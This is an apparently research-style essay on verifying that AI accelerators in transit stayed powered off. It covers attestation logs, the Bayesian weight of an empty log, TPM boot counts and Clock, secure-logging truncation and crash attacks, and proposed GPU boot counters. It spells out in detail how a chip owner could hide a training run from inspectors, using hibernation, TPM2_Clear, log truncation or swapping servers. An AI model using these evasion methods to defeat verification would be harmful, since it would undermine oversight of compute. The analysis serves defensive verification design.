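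These requests would leave a trace only if the machine was online. Nertney mentions options for verification on isolated networks, though these risk relying on outdated information about revoked certificates. In ordinary operation, the owner can also run the GPU without verifying anything.

Software that reports a GPU's location or activity to its maker would have a similar gap if it ran on the owner's server. The owner could run the GPU in a server without the software, or keep the server offline for ten days.

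### Newer GPUs and other accelerators

Public evidence shows that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, changes the boot sequence and encryption, but it does not settle whether the report has a boot count. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver code that a Blackwell GSP can start through SEC2 as well as through the FSP. They suspect that NVIDIA is moving more of the early security work to SEC2. A boot count designed for Hopper's sequence might therefore miss a start on Blackwell unless it covered both routes.

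Asad and Grunseid confirm that they could turn confidential computing on or off separately for each B200 in their server. They also found that Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode protects only the connection to the server, so the protected mode is more practical for large training jobs on Blackwell. This encryption doesn't affect whether a GPU keeps a record of earlier starts.

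NVIDIA has published documents about the components around the Rubin GPU. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists two parts used in Rubin servers, the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs, and the ConnectX-9 network card, among those that attest through SPDM. Inspectors could check these parts as well as the GPU, which would make a replaced network card easier to notice. However, the documents do not establish what the Rubin GPU itself signs. An owner could also run the GPU in another server with different switches and cards.

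Researchers have also designed confidential computing for Graphcore's AI processors, called IPUs, and for neural processing units (NPUs). Gu and colleagues note that designers of such systems generally have more freedom to customize the hardware. *Graviton*, a 2018 proposal for NVIDIA's GPUs, required changes to the GPU's command processor, but NVIDIA's hardware is closed, so the researchers could only evaluate the design by emulation.

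A signed boot count would also require changing the start-up code and protected storage. An inspectorate can test a finished GPU for such a count, but if it finds none, only the manufacturer can add one.

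## Why is a missing log entry weak evidence that nothing ran?

NVIDIA publishes no boot count among its GPU claims, so an inspectorate might search the attestation logs that a remote service keeps. The logs would have no entry whether the GPU spent the full two weeks in a crate or the owner ran it for ten of those days without requesting a report. How much the missing entry proves depends on how likely a hidden run was to leave one.

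### Four ways to leave no entry

A run can be missing from the record for four reasons:

1. Nothing required a record. The owner can run an H100 with confidential-computing mode off, or check its reports locally, so that no report reaches a remote service.
2. The record did not survive. A TPM's registers lose the measurements of a hidden boot when the power goes off, and a remote service may delete old entries before anyone searches them.
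3. Somebody cut the record off. If the log is on the server's own disk, the owner can delete every line written after dispatch.
4. The verifier saw another device's record. Suppose the owner ships two GPUs and runs one of them. If the inspectors never matched the label on each card to the key inside it, the owner can give them the identity certificate of the GPU that stayed in its crate.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Signing every entry doesn't help if the relevant entry was never written, and a service that keeps its logs for ten years may still search them for the wrong device.

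Coverage, written r, is the probability that a hidden run leaves a trace the verifier sees. It is the product of four probabilities: that the run produces a record, that the record survives, that nobody cuts it from the log, and that the verifier looks at the right device's record. Each is conditional on the ones before it. If all four are 0.9, coverage is about 0.66. If the owner can run the chip without producing a record, coverage is zero.

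### What an empty search is worth

Let p be the probability, before anyone searches the log, that the owner carried out a hidden run. Assume for now that a dormant chip never produces an entry. An empty search can then come about in two ways. With probability p(1 − r), the owner ran the chip and left no trace. With probability 1 − p, the chip stayed off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

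P(hidden run | no entry) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 5%, so that 500 of 10,000 shipments include a hidden run. If r = 0, all 10,000 searches find nothing, and the probability of a hidden run stays at 5%. If r = 0.5, the searches find 250 of the runs and miss the other 250, so 250 of the 9,750 empty searches, or about 2.6%, missed a run. If r = 0.99, only 5 of the 9,505 empty searches, or about 0.05%, missed one.

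The starting probability matters too, and rival states are unlikely to agree on it.

| Coverage r | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

If a search of the logs has coverage r, meaning the probability that it would find a hidden run, then finding nothing multiplies the odds of a hidden run by 1 − r. To lower the probability of a hidden run to 1%, a verifier who starts at 5% needs coverage of about 0.81, and one who starts at 50% needs 0.99.

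### Why honest use cannot supply the coverage figure

An inspectorate should not estimate r for the shipment from ordinary customers. Suppose 99 of every 100 GPU starts at a cloud company left a log entry. Those customers either wanted attestation or had no reason to avoid it. An owner who is hiding a run wants to leave no entry and can choose how to run the chip, so r for the shipment may be lower than 0.99.

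An owner who knows several ways to run the chip can choose the one least likely to leave a log entry, so the relevant coverage is the coverage of that method. For example, a run with remote attestation might leave an entry 99% of the time, and an offline run might never leave one. Coverage against a careful owner is then zero, even if almost no honest customer works offline.

The verifier may not know how likely an owner who hides a run is to do it offline. Let c be that probability, so that r = 0.99(1 − c). If c is 10%, r is about 0.89, and an empty search lowers the probability of a hidden run from 5% to 0.6%. If c is 90%, r is about 0.1, and the probability falls only to 4.5%. The empty log does not help the verifier choose between these values of c.

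Searching the logs of more shipments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an owner runs the chips on every trip, and c is 50%. One search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 2.59%, and ten lower it only to 2.56%. The later searches add little because the first already nearly rules out a careless cheat, and no number of searches can rule out a careful one.

Tests would be better than customer statistics. An inspectorate could ask a team to run sample GPUs in secret by every method the team can think of, then count how many runs by each method appear in the log. The lowest detection rate would only be an upper limit on coverage, because the owner may know a method that the team missed. To justify a value of r near 1, the inspectorate would need a mechanism that records every start whatever the owner does.

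### When silence counts as evidence

Philosophers have used similar arithmetic to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008), a reply to the philosopher Elliott Sober, discusses his example of a search for fossils. If two species have a common ancestor, animals intermediate between them probably once lived, so an intermediate fossil would support common ancestry. The dispute is over what it means if an expedition finds none.

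Sober thinks the slogan is false if taken literally. If finding a fossil would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to find one must make it less likely. A post on Read the Sequences, a website of essays about reasoning, explains why. The probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after its two possible outcomes, so if one outcome would raise the probability, the other must lower it. But the drop may be tiny, so Sober interprets the slogan to mean that absence is often only very weak evidence.

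On this account, an empty log is some evidence that nothing ran, except when coverage is exactly zero, as it may be for an offline run.

Strevens suggests another reading, on which absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He calls evidence objective, roughly, when investigators agree on the probabilities that give it its weight. If an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate animal, investigators who disagree about how easily such fossils form can still agree that the animal existed, because the probability of finding its fossil would otherwise be zero.

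Their disagreement does matter if the expedition finds nothing. The weight of that result depends on how likely the expedition was to find nothing even if the animal existed, which depends on how the animal lived, whether any specimen fossilized, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists may agree that the result counts against the animal's existence but have no agreed way to decide how much.

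Attestation logs have the same asymmetry. A genuine entry showing that the GPU started on day 5 proves that it was not dormant, even if the log misses many other runs. How strongly an empty log suggests that the GPU stayed off depends on 1 − r. Because the two parties have opposite interests in that number, an owner will argue that the log catches nearly everything, and a suspicious rival will point to offline runs.

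Strevens interprets the slogan without fully endorsing it. One of its consequences, which he calls "a rather extreme doctrine," is that no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless the searchers had explored the whole space. This exception is useful for shipments. If the hardware had to record every start, and the verifier could confirm that the record was complete, searching the record would be like digging everywhere a fossil could be.

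He also sets aside two other cases of having no evidence, in which the expedition has not reported back or its truck broke down before it reached the site. Neither case provides any information about the animal. Likewise, if a log service failed to reply or lost its entries for days 2 to 12, an inspectorate should not treat that as a search that found nothing.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer challenges the idea that absent evidence counts only when investigators strongly expected to find some. Researchers who study the distant past often use absent evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer argues that they are justified because the absence gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. An inspectorate could similarly use an empty log as a reason to check whether the warehouses on the route had enough electricity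 to run the servers. However, an owner may have planned the run so that the log would be empty, a kind of deception that geologists don't face when they study rocks.

A missing entry is therefore strong evidence that the chip stayed off if three conditions hold: the verifier has completed the search, any available way of running the chip would almost certainly have left an entry, and both parties accept the reasons for believing this. Ordinary attestation logs don't meet the second condition, because the chip could have run in ways they might not record.

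### Deleted entries and convenient crashes

A similar problem arises in secure logging, where an intruder breaks into a machine and wants to remove the evidence. Many designs authenticate each entry with a secret key, compute the next key from it with a one-way function, and erase the old key. An intruder who steals the current key cannot compute earlier keys, and so cannot rewrite earlier entries. Researchers call this property forward security.

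An intruder can still delete the end of the log. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik) calls this a truncation attack and shows that several earlier designs are vulnerable to it. In those designs, each entry's authentication data protects only that entry and the ones before it, so a shortened log looks like a genuine log from an earlier time. A remote server can't detect the cut unless it has the expected number of entries. *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues, 2017) notes that few designs resist truncation, even though the latest entries are usually the ones that point to the intruder.

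Truncation is especially convenient for the owner of a shipped chip. Suppose the server's log has 40 entries at dispatch and the hidden run adds three. If the owner deletes those three, the inspector at site B finds 40 valid entries. An administrator of a busy server might wonder why its log had stopped growing, but the inspector expects no new entries because the chip was supposed to be off.

Even when a log is visibly damaged, the damage may have an innocent explanation. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes a "crash attack", in which an intruder deletes entries and then crashes the machine. In earlier forward-secure designs, the resulting log looks the same as one left by a real crash, such as a power failure, so the intruder can blame the crash for the missing entries.

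This excuse is plausible because real crashes destroy entries. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) explains that a computer holds new entries and updates to old ones in temporary memory before writing them to disk. A crash can erase the new entries and leave the old ones inconsistent, so the verifier has to decide how much of the end of the log to treat as unreliable.

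The estimate of how many entries a crash could affect is based on how many the temporary memory can hold. If it holds 50 and the last entry on the disk is number 1,000, the crash may have damaged entries 951 to 1,000 or erased entries 1,001 to 1,050. The verifier must treat all 100 entries as unreliable. A hidden run that wrote only three entries could easily fall within that range.

Blass and Noubir's design, SLiC, encrypts each log entry and writes it to a pseudorandom position in the file. An intruder who can't tell which entries are newest can only delete entries at random. The verifier can reconstruct the order of the entries, so it can distinguish a real crash, which loses the latest entries, from an attack, which leaves scattered gaps.

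But Avizheh and colleagues show that SLiC fails against an insider who can read the log file after every write. By comparing successive versions, the insider learns where each new entry went and can return the system to an earlier state. An owner who can copy the disk at any time has this access. They also show that no design can stop such an insider if the verifier relies only on a secret key. Their solution adds a small protected memory to the device, which stores one key that changes with every entry and another that changes at random intervals.

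Inspectors can make it harder to blame a crash for missing or damaged log entries by confirming, when a server is shipped, that it shut down properly and saved its log. A server that stays off has no new entries in temporary memory to lose, so a later power failure can't explain the gaps or damage unless somebody had started the machine. The owner would have to offer another explanation, such as a disk that broke when the crate fell.

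A later paper, *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019), describes a scheme for recovering lost entries instead of working out who caused the loss. The scheme combines each entry with the contents of several cells in a table, so the surviving cells contain enough information to rebuild missing entries. With five cells per entry, the table is only 12% larger than a plain list, and the scheme can recover up to √n lost entries out of n, or 100 out of 10,000. This would make small deletions pointless, but the scheme cannot recover an entry that the machine never wrote.

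The research on logging also assumes an attacker who arrives after logging has begun. In *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, Van der Veeken (2018) considers a setting much like a shipment, in which a military device leaves a secure site, operates for a long time in hostile territory without contact, and eventually returns for inspection. If an enemy captures the device, no security measure can stop the enemy from logging false information afterward. The scheme instead protects the entries made before the capture, which may reveal how and when it happened.

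The owner has the server from the moment the inspectors leave site A, so the only entries made before the "capture" are ones the inspectors could already read at dispatch. Ma and Tsudik note that protecting later entries requires help from a remote trusted server or a trusted hardware component in the machine. The owner can stop the machine from reaching any remote server, so a reliable record of the transit would have to come from hardware that the owner cannot control.

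### Entries with innocent causes

A log entry does not by itself prove a violation. A customs officer might switch on a server to check that it matches the paperwork, or a technician might test it during a repair. Neither would use enough computation to matter under most agreements.

Let f be the probability that a shipment without a hidden run produces an innocent entry. After the verifier finds an entry, the probability of a hidden run is:

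P(hidden run | entry) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

For the same 10,000 shipments, with p = 5%, r = 0.99 and f = 10%, the log records 495 of the 500 hidden runs but also 950 innocent starts. Only 34% of the shipments with an entry therefore had a hidden run. If f falls to 1%, there are 95 innocent entries and the figure rises to 84%. Innocent starts have much less effect on how much a missing entry tells us. With r = 0.5 and f = 10%, the probability of a hidden run when there is no entry is 2.8%, compared with 2.6% when there are no innocent starts.

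An owner could use innocent starts to hide training. If the log records that a server started but not how long it ran, the owner could arrange a genuine repair, leave the server on afterward and train a model for ten days without adding a log entry. An owner who ships often could also schedule many harmless tests, so that inspectors come to treat an unexplained start as routine.

Other people might also have reasons to create an entry. Ma and Tsudik mention that intruders sometimes tamper with logs to frame innocent users. During a shipment, someone with access to the warehouse could frame the owner without tampering with the log, by starting the server for a minute and leaving the owner to explain a genuine record. The owner would have a better defense if a customs office or an independent repairer had recorded when each legitimate start began and ended, because the verifier could then compare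 those times with the log.

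## Would a boot count in every signed report expose a hidden start?

A remote log gains an entry only if somebody sends it one, but a count stored in the machine rises at each start, so an owner can't avoid the increase by working offline. TPM 2.0 chips already keep such a count and include it in every attestation they sign.

Suppose inspectors at site A boot a server, and its TPM signs a report with a count of 41. They keep the report as an anchor for comparison with later evidence, and watch the operator switch the server off. The inspectors at site B have to boot the server to get a new report, so they expect a count of 42. If the report shows 43, somebody booted the server once on the way.

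A boot count alone would miss several kinds of hidden run. Other fields in the same report expose most of them, but no field reveals that the owner ran the GPU in a different server.

### The fields a TPM signs

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines the structure that begins every TPM attestation. This structure contains the verifier's nonce, the TPM's firmware version and four values about time and restarts. The requested data, such as register values, comes after it.

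| Field | What it holds | What raises or sets it | What lowers or clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | A time in milliseconds | Time passing while the TPM has power, or a command that moves it forward | TPM2_Clear; sudden power loss can also take it back by up to 70 minutes |
| resetCount | Number of full starts | A power-on or reboot that restores no saved TPM state | TPM2_Clear |
| restartCount | Number of other interruptions since the last full start | Waking from sleep or hibernation, or starting a new chain of measurements without rebooting | A full start, or TPM2_Clear |
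| Safe | Whether Clock is certain not to repeat an earlier reading | The next save of Clock to permanent memory | Sudden power loss |

The TPM2_Clear command prepares a TPM for a new owner. A legitimate buyer might run it, but a dishonest owner could also use it to reset the boot count to zero.

Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)*, the manual page for a command-line tool, shows what an inspector would see. In its sample output, Clock is 13,673,142 milliseconds (about 3 hours 48 minutes), both counts are zero and the safe flag is "yes". The tool also returns a signature over these values. Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)* describes a similar tool that returns no signature, so its output from an owner's machine would be useless as evidence.

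The count is meant to expose reboot attacks such as the hidden run. The Trusted Computing Group explains that without the count, a machine could report a trusted state, carry out a transaction in an untrusted state, and then report a trusted state again, leaving the transaction undetected.

These definitions come from the 2019 edition. The latest edition listed in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is version 185, from March 2026, so inspectors would need to check which edition a server's TPM follows.

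### Comparing the two reports

The inspector may not see the numbers 41 and 42. A device's reset count, restart count and firmware version together could identify it, which would let outsiders link reports signed by different keys. To protect privacy, the TPM adds a constant to each of these values before signing, unless the signing key belongs to its endorsement or platform hierarchy. (A hierarchy is a family of keys that the TPM derives from one secret seed.)

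The constant stays the same for the lifetime of a key. If it adds 70,000 to a reset count of 41, the dispatch report shows 70,041. The receipt report then shows 70,042 if the chip stayed off in transit. The inspector needs only the difference between the two numbers, which is meaningless unless the same key signs both reports.

The owner has the TPM for two weeks and might try to have it sign a made-up report with a count of 42. The Trusted Computing Group's specification prevents this with "restricted" signing keys. Every genuine attestation starts with a fixed value, and the TPM will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that starts with that value. The inspectors should accept only a restricted key that cannot leave the TPM, and confirm both properties at dispatch.

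The owner also can't bring the count back to 42 by starting the server over and over until the number wraps around. A 32-bit count has about 4.3 billion values, so wrapping around would take 136 years at one start per second.

A count of 43 still leaves open whether the extra start was a short test or a long training run.

### Adding powered time

Clock can help separate these cases because, on a typical server, it advances only while the machine is on. Suppose it reads 5,000,000,000 milliseconds in the dispatch report. The server runs for another five minutes before the operator shuts it down, and the inspector at site B requests a report five minutes after starting it. If nobody turned the server on in between, Clock should read about 5,000,600,000 in the new report.

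A hidden run of three days adds:

3 × 24 × 60 × 60 × 1,000 = 259,200,000 milliseconds

Clock would then read about 5,259,800,000 milliseconds. A five-minute customs test would add only 300,000. An agreement could allow short tests and open an inquiry if the extra time passed, say, two hours. The owner could no longer use a genuine repair to hide a long run, although Clock would not show whether the server was training or idle.

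The measurement has some error because the TPM counts in working memory and may save Clock to permanent memory as rarely as every 2^22 milliseconds (about 70 minutes). If somebody cuts the power just before a save, the TPM resumes from the last saved value and loses almost the whole interval, so Clock can read lower at receipt than it did at dispatch.

If the safe flag was "yes", an orderly shutdown avoids this error, because the operating system signals the TPM to save the full value. Inspectors should insist on an orderly shutdown at dispatch. Even if the owner cut the power abruptly after the three-day run, Clock would still show an increase of at least 255 million milliseconds.

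The safe flag may also help expose a hidden start. In the Trusted Computing Group's (2014) reference code, a TPM keeps the flag's saved value after an orderly shutdown and otherwise sets it to "no", which marks Clock as unsafe. If inspectors saw an orderly shutdown with the flag at "yes" and found it at "no" on arrival, the server may have been on in between. An owner who shut the server down properly after the hidden run would not leave this sign.

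An owner could try to exploit the rounding by running the server in short sessions and cutting power before each save. But a three-day run would take at least 62 sessions of less than 70 minutes. Each session would raise resetCount, so the receipt report would show at least 104 instead of 42.

The owner can also slow Clock down. The Trusted Computing Group requires a TPM to keep time to within 15%, but lets authorized software adjust the rate, and puts the worst combined error at 32.5%. Even if Clock ran slow by that much, a three-day run would add about 175 million milliseconds to it, or just over two days.

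A large increase in Clock can be innocent, because software can move Clock forward to match the real date. Under the specification, system software is expected to do this after a start, to make up for time the machine was off. If the server's operating system did so at site B before the inspector requested a report, Clock would jump by two weeks, and the inspectors could no longer tell from it how long the server had been on. They should therefore boot their own software and read Clock before anything adjusts it.

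Some TPMs may also power their timing circuit separately from the rest of the chip. Clock could then advance while the server was off, so inspectors would need to test each server model before relying on Clock. On a server that passes this test, a small increase is stronger evidence that the server stayed off than a large increase is that it ran, because software can move Clock forward but can't move it back without clearing the TPM.

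### Hidden runs that leave the count at 42

Hibernation lets an owner start a server without adding to resetCount. Before hibernating, the operating system has the TPM save its state, and the machine then loses power completely. The TPM treats the next start as a continuation, so it increments restartCount instead of resetCount.

The owner can use this at either end of the run. In one version, the operator hibernates the server at dispatch instead of shutting it down, and the inspectors see the lights go out as usual. When the owner starts the server on day 2, restartCount rises to 1 and resetCount stays at 41. The owner trains for three days and then shuts the server down fully. The inspector's boot raises resetCount to 42 and returns restartCount to zero, the same values the server would show if it had stayed off.

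In the other version, the operator shuts the server down properly at dispatch. The hidden start raises resetCount to 42, and the owner hibernates the server after the run. When the inspector boots it, the TPM still has its saved state and raises only restartCount. The report shows the expected resetCount of 42, but a restartCount of 1.

| What happened in transit | resetCount at receipt | restartCount at receipt | Increase in Clock |
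|---|---|---|---|
| Server stayed off | 42 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Three-day run, then full shutdown | 43 | 0 | 3 days 10 minutes |
| Three-day run, then hibernation | 42 | 1 | 3 days 10 minutes |
| Hibernation at dispatch, three-day run, then full shutdown | 42 | 0 | 3 days 10 minutes |
| Server left on for three days after the dispatch report | 42 | 0 | 3 days 10 minutes |
| GPU run for three days in another server | 42 | 0 | 10 minutes |

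The table applies only if the inspectors' software doesn't itself start a new chain of measurements, which would also raise restartCount, and if the inspectors use the report from the first boot at site B. If they reboot before requesting a report, a server that the owner had hibernated shows 43 and 0, the same as a server that stayed off in transit and then booted twice.

The simplest way to avoid a new boot is to leave the server on. If the inspectors leave after collecting their report, the owner can keep the server running for three days before loading it onto a truck. The dispatch check should therefore end with inspectors confirming that the server has fully shut down and then lost power. They could check for hibernation by booting the server once more before it leaves, confirming that resetCount rises, and then repeating the shutdown. This would make the anchor 42 and the expected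 count at site B 43.

If nobody can confirm the power-off, the reports have to include time as well as a boot count. The time since the last start returns to zero at the next start, so it is enough only if the server is still running when the inspector reads it. Clock is more useful for a shipment because it keeps a running total across starts.

### Clearing the TPM and counting up again

The owner could use TPM2_Clear to defeat both the count and Clock. After the hidden run, the owner clears the TPM, which sets both to zero. The owner then reboots the server 41 times, moves Clock forward to the value the inspectors expect and shuts the server down. At five minutes per reboot, this takes about three and a half hours. The receipt boot raises the count to 42.

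This trick works only if the key used for the dispatch report survives. Clearing the TPM replaces the seed behind its storage hierarchy, so keys in that hierarchy stop working. Primary keys in the endorsement hierarchy come from a different seed, and the TPM can regenerate them afterward. A report signed by one of these keys would show the true count without an added constant, but it would leave the inspectors open to the trick.

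The inspectors should instead use a key that TPM2_Clear destroys, even though its reports obscure the count. If the key no longer works at site B, somebody has cleared or damaged the TPM. This doesn't show whether the server ran, but the owner has lost the evidence that it stayed off and would have to explain why.

TPMs also support a kind of counter that clearing the TPM cannot roll back. The Trusted Computing Group requires each new counter to start above any value that a counter of the same name has held in that TPM, so deleting and recreating a counter can't restore an old value. But these counters rise only when software sends a command. An owner could boot the server with firmware that never sends it, and the counter would stay the same through the hidden run.

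Even resetCount depends partly on the server's firmware. The TPM counts a start only after the firmware sends it a startup command. An owner with physical access could disconnect the TPM before starting the server, or install firmware that skips the command. If the owner then restored the original setup before the server reached site B, the count would still be 41 just before the inspector's boot.

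### The server's count and the GPU's count

The last row of the table is the hardest case to detect with a TPM. The owner takes the GPU out of its server on day 2, runs it in another server for three days, and puts it back. The original server stays off while the GPU is out, so its TPM correctly reports one new boot and ten minutes of powered time.

A TPM might therefore detect every time the GPU runs in its original server, but miss any runs if the owner moves it to another server. Seals could make the GPU harder to remove, but the evidence that it stayed off would then depend on the seals.

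The GPU therefore needs its own count, in the report that it signs with its own key. Such a count is absent from NVIDIA's published claims. An agreement that required one would also have to define a "start", because a GPU can restart while its server stays on, and its driver can reload without a full GPU reset. The two candidate designs would raise the count either in the GPU's fixed boot code or later, when the driver starts the GPU System Processor (GSP). They would probably behave as follows:

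| Event | Server's resetCount | GPU count in fixed boot code | GPU count at GSP start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server starts and loads the driver | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Server starts without the driver | Rises | Rises | No change |
| GPU resets while the server stays on | No change | Rises | Rises when the driver restarts the GSP |
| Driver reloads without resetting the GPU | No change | No change | Rises if the driver restarts the GSP |
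| New job begins on a running GPU | No change | No change | No change |
| GPU starts in another server with a driver | No change | Rises | Rises |

For a crate that should stay closed, keeping the count in boot code is probably the better choice, because the driver can't bypass that count. An occasional false alarm from a briefly powered card is acceptable.

A GPU's boot count might not rise by exactly one even if nobody started it in transit. Suppose the count is 41 at dispatch and the GPU arrives with confidential-computing mode off. The inspector's power-on raises the count to 42, and the reset that turns the mode on raises it to 43. If the GPU had arrived with the mode already on, a count of 43 would reveal a hidden start. Inspectors should therefore follow a fixed procedure at both sites, record each reset they cause and subtract these resets from the total.

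The last two rows also show why the GPU needs to record how long it has been powered on. If an inspector leaves the GPU running, the owner can send it any number of jobs without another start. If customs officers legitimately start the GPU once in another server, the owner could then leave it on for three days without changing the final count. A running total of the GPU's own powered time would distinguish that run from a short test.

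### The boot claims in RFC 9711

A standard format for these values already exists. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, the specification published as RFC 9711, define three claims about starts:

- **Uptime** is the number of seconds since the device or one of its components last booted.
- **Bootcount** is the number of times the device or component has booted. It requires storage that keeps its contents without power.
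- **Bootseed** is a value created at each boot, which lets a verifier distinguish reports from different boots.

In the shipment, bootcount would be 41 at dispatch and 42 after the first boot at site B, or 43 if there was a hidden start. Uptime would not reveal a hidden start, since it would be about 300 seconds at receipt in both cases because the inspector's boot resets it. But uptime would expose a machine that arrived still running. A count of 41 with an uptime of 1,209,600 seconds would mean that the device had been on for the full fortnight.

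The seed would change after an honest trip as well as after a hidden run, like the random tick nonce in older TPMs. It could still help inspectors check that reports they collected at different times came from the same boot. Lundblade and colleagues note that the seed is usually public, so a device must not use it as a secret.

The format can also record separate boot counts for a server and its GPUs. A token can contain "submodules", which are separate sets of claims about parts of a device, such as the network cards in a router. A server's token could have a bootcount of 42 for the server and 117 for one of its GPUs. The verifier would compare each count with that part's count at dispatch.

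These claims are all optional, so a device can comply with the standard without reporting a boot count, and software that doesn't recognize the claim will normally ignore it. An agreement would have to require each GPU to report bootcount and sign it itself.

It would also have to specify whether a warm reset counts as a boot, whether an owner may set the number back to zero, and at what point in the start-up it has to rise. Lundblade and colleagues do not say in their short definition, so two manufacturers could both report a "bootcount" and mean different events. The standard also has no claim for total powered time across boots. To report something like the TPM's Clock, a GPU would need an additional claim, which the format allows manufacturers to add.

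The inspector can receive the claims either as evidence signed by the device or as results signed by a verification service that has checked the evidence. According to Lundblade and colleagues, such a service may forward claims unchanged, modify them or replace them with a summary. An inspectorate that receives only "pass" has no boot count to compare with 41, so it should obtain the signed evidence, or at least a commitment that the service will pass the count on unchanged.

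### Raising the count before other code runs

A count is useful only if the owner can't run the chip without raising it. The safest place to raise it is the boot code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. At power-on or reset, this code would:

1. Read the stored count.
2. Add one and write the new value.
3. Read it back to confirm that the write succeeded, and halt if it didn't.
4. Load and start the next stage of firmware.

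The chip has to save the new count before it starts its firmware, because the owner controls the power. If the firmware started first, the owner could cut the power before the count was saved or load firmware that skipped the save. When the chip saves the count first, cutting the power early can prevent a run but can't produce an uncounted run. An interrupted start may raise the count without any useful work being done, which would lead to an inquiry rather than a missed violation.

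This argument assumes that the owner cannot alter the stored count or restore an earlier value, even with physical access to the chip.

The component that signs the report must also read the count directly from that storage. If the driver supplied the number, a modified driver could replace 43 with 42 before the GPU signed it.

A chipmaker may be able to build on an existing root of trust, such as the open-source designs Caliptra and OpenTitan. Many other devices use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method of deriving a device's identity from a secret in the chip and a measurement of its early firmware. Like the H100's attestation key, a DICE identity can be the same at every start with the same firmware, so DICE does not by itself require a boot count.

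It is unconfirmed whether Caliptra or OpenTitan signs a boot count that survives power-off. An inspectorate could examine their published designs, but it would also have to check the finished chip, since a manufacturer can change a design or leave parts of it out. Of the designs considered here, only TPM 2.0 clearly signs such a count, but it counts the starts of a device other than the AI chip.

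## Which logs would reveal that an entry was removed or never written?

A boot count is a very short log, and a full log could also record what ran and for how long. Some designs make it possible to detect that an entry was deleted, and a few also prevent the chip from working until it has written an entry.

Suppose inspectors at site A read a GPU's log, find 40 entries and keep a record of its state as an anchor. The owner secretly boots the GPU on day 2, which ought to add entry 41. The inspector at site B can detect this only if four conditions hold:

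1. **Every run forces an entry.** Otherwise the owner can choose a way of running the chip that writes nothing.
2. **Nobody can remove or change an entry unseen.** Otherwise the owner can delete entry 41 or make it look harmless.
3. **The verifier holds an anchor from dispatch.** Otherwise the owner can replace the whole log with a new one.
4. **The report at receipt proves where the log ends.** Otherwise the owner can cut off entry 41 and present the first 40, which match the anchor.

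Most cryptographic research on logs concerns the second condition, but the owner of a shipped chip would more likely exploit a failure of the first or fourth.

### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry has a hash that also depends on the previous hash:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) || entry n)

This has the same form as the TPM's extend rule. The difference is that the log keeps every intermediate hash and continues across restarts.

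Suppose a log has three entries, and h(0) is a string of zeros. If the owner deletes entry 2 and its hash, the verifier computes H(h(1) || entry 3), which doesn't match the stored h(3) because the machine computed h(3) from h(2). But if the owner deletes entry 3 and its hash, the remaining two entries still form a valid log.

The owner can also repair the chain after deleting entry 2, because anyone can compute H. The owner calculates H(h(1) || entry 3) and stores it as the new second hash. A verifier who kept the original h(3) would notice either deletion, but the chain protects entries only up to the last hash kept by someone the owner doesn't control.

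Suppose entry 1 of a shipment's log records the dispatch boot, and the inspectors keep the hash h(1) to check the log against later. If a hidden run then adds entries 2 and 3, the owner can delete both, and the remaining log will still match h(1).

The chain becomes useful if the chip stores the latest hash in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and signs it together with the inspector's nonce. If the chip stayed off in transit, the receipt boot would produce H(h(1) || receipt entry), which the inspector can calculate from the anchor. After the hidden run, the chip would instead sign a hash computed from h(3), and the owner could explain the difference only by handing over entries 2 and 3. The entries can stay on an ordinary disk, since the chip has to protect only the latest hash.

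### Keys that change with each entry

Another way to stop the owner from repairing a broken chain is forward security, in which the machine replaces its secret key after each entry. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that may fall into an attacker's hands and that only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the machine does the following for entry j:

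1. It computes the next value in a hash chain, Y(j), from Y(j−1) and the entry.
2. It uses the current key, A(j), to compute a message authentication code for Y(j). This is a short tag that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It hashes A(j) to get the next key, A(j+1), and erases A(j).

The trusted computer knows the starting key, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. After entry 40, the only key left on the machine is A(41), so an intruder can't recompute the earlier tags.

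In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) developed a similar approach, first circulated in 1998. According to Ma and Tsudik, Bellare and Yee were the first to define this kind of protection for audit logs, and their design also numbers the entries. With both designs, an intruder can still cut entries from the end of an open log.

Schneier and Kelsey protect the end of the log with a closing record. The machine writes a final timestamped entry and erases the last key. Nobody can then shorten the log and close it at an earlier point, because the key for that point no longer exists. Closing the log at dispatch would not cover a hidden run in transit, because the run would come after the closing record.

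Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deleted log entry, but preventing deletion takes write-once hardware such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. John Kelsey later wrote, in a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that cryptographic logs also work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

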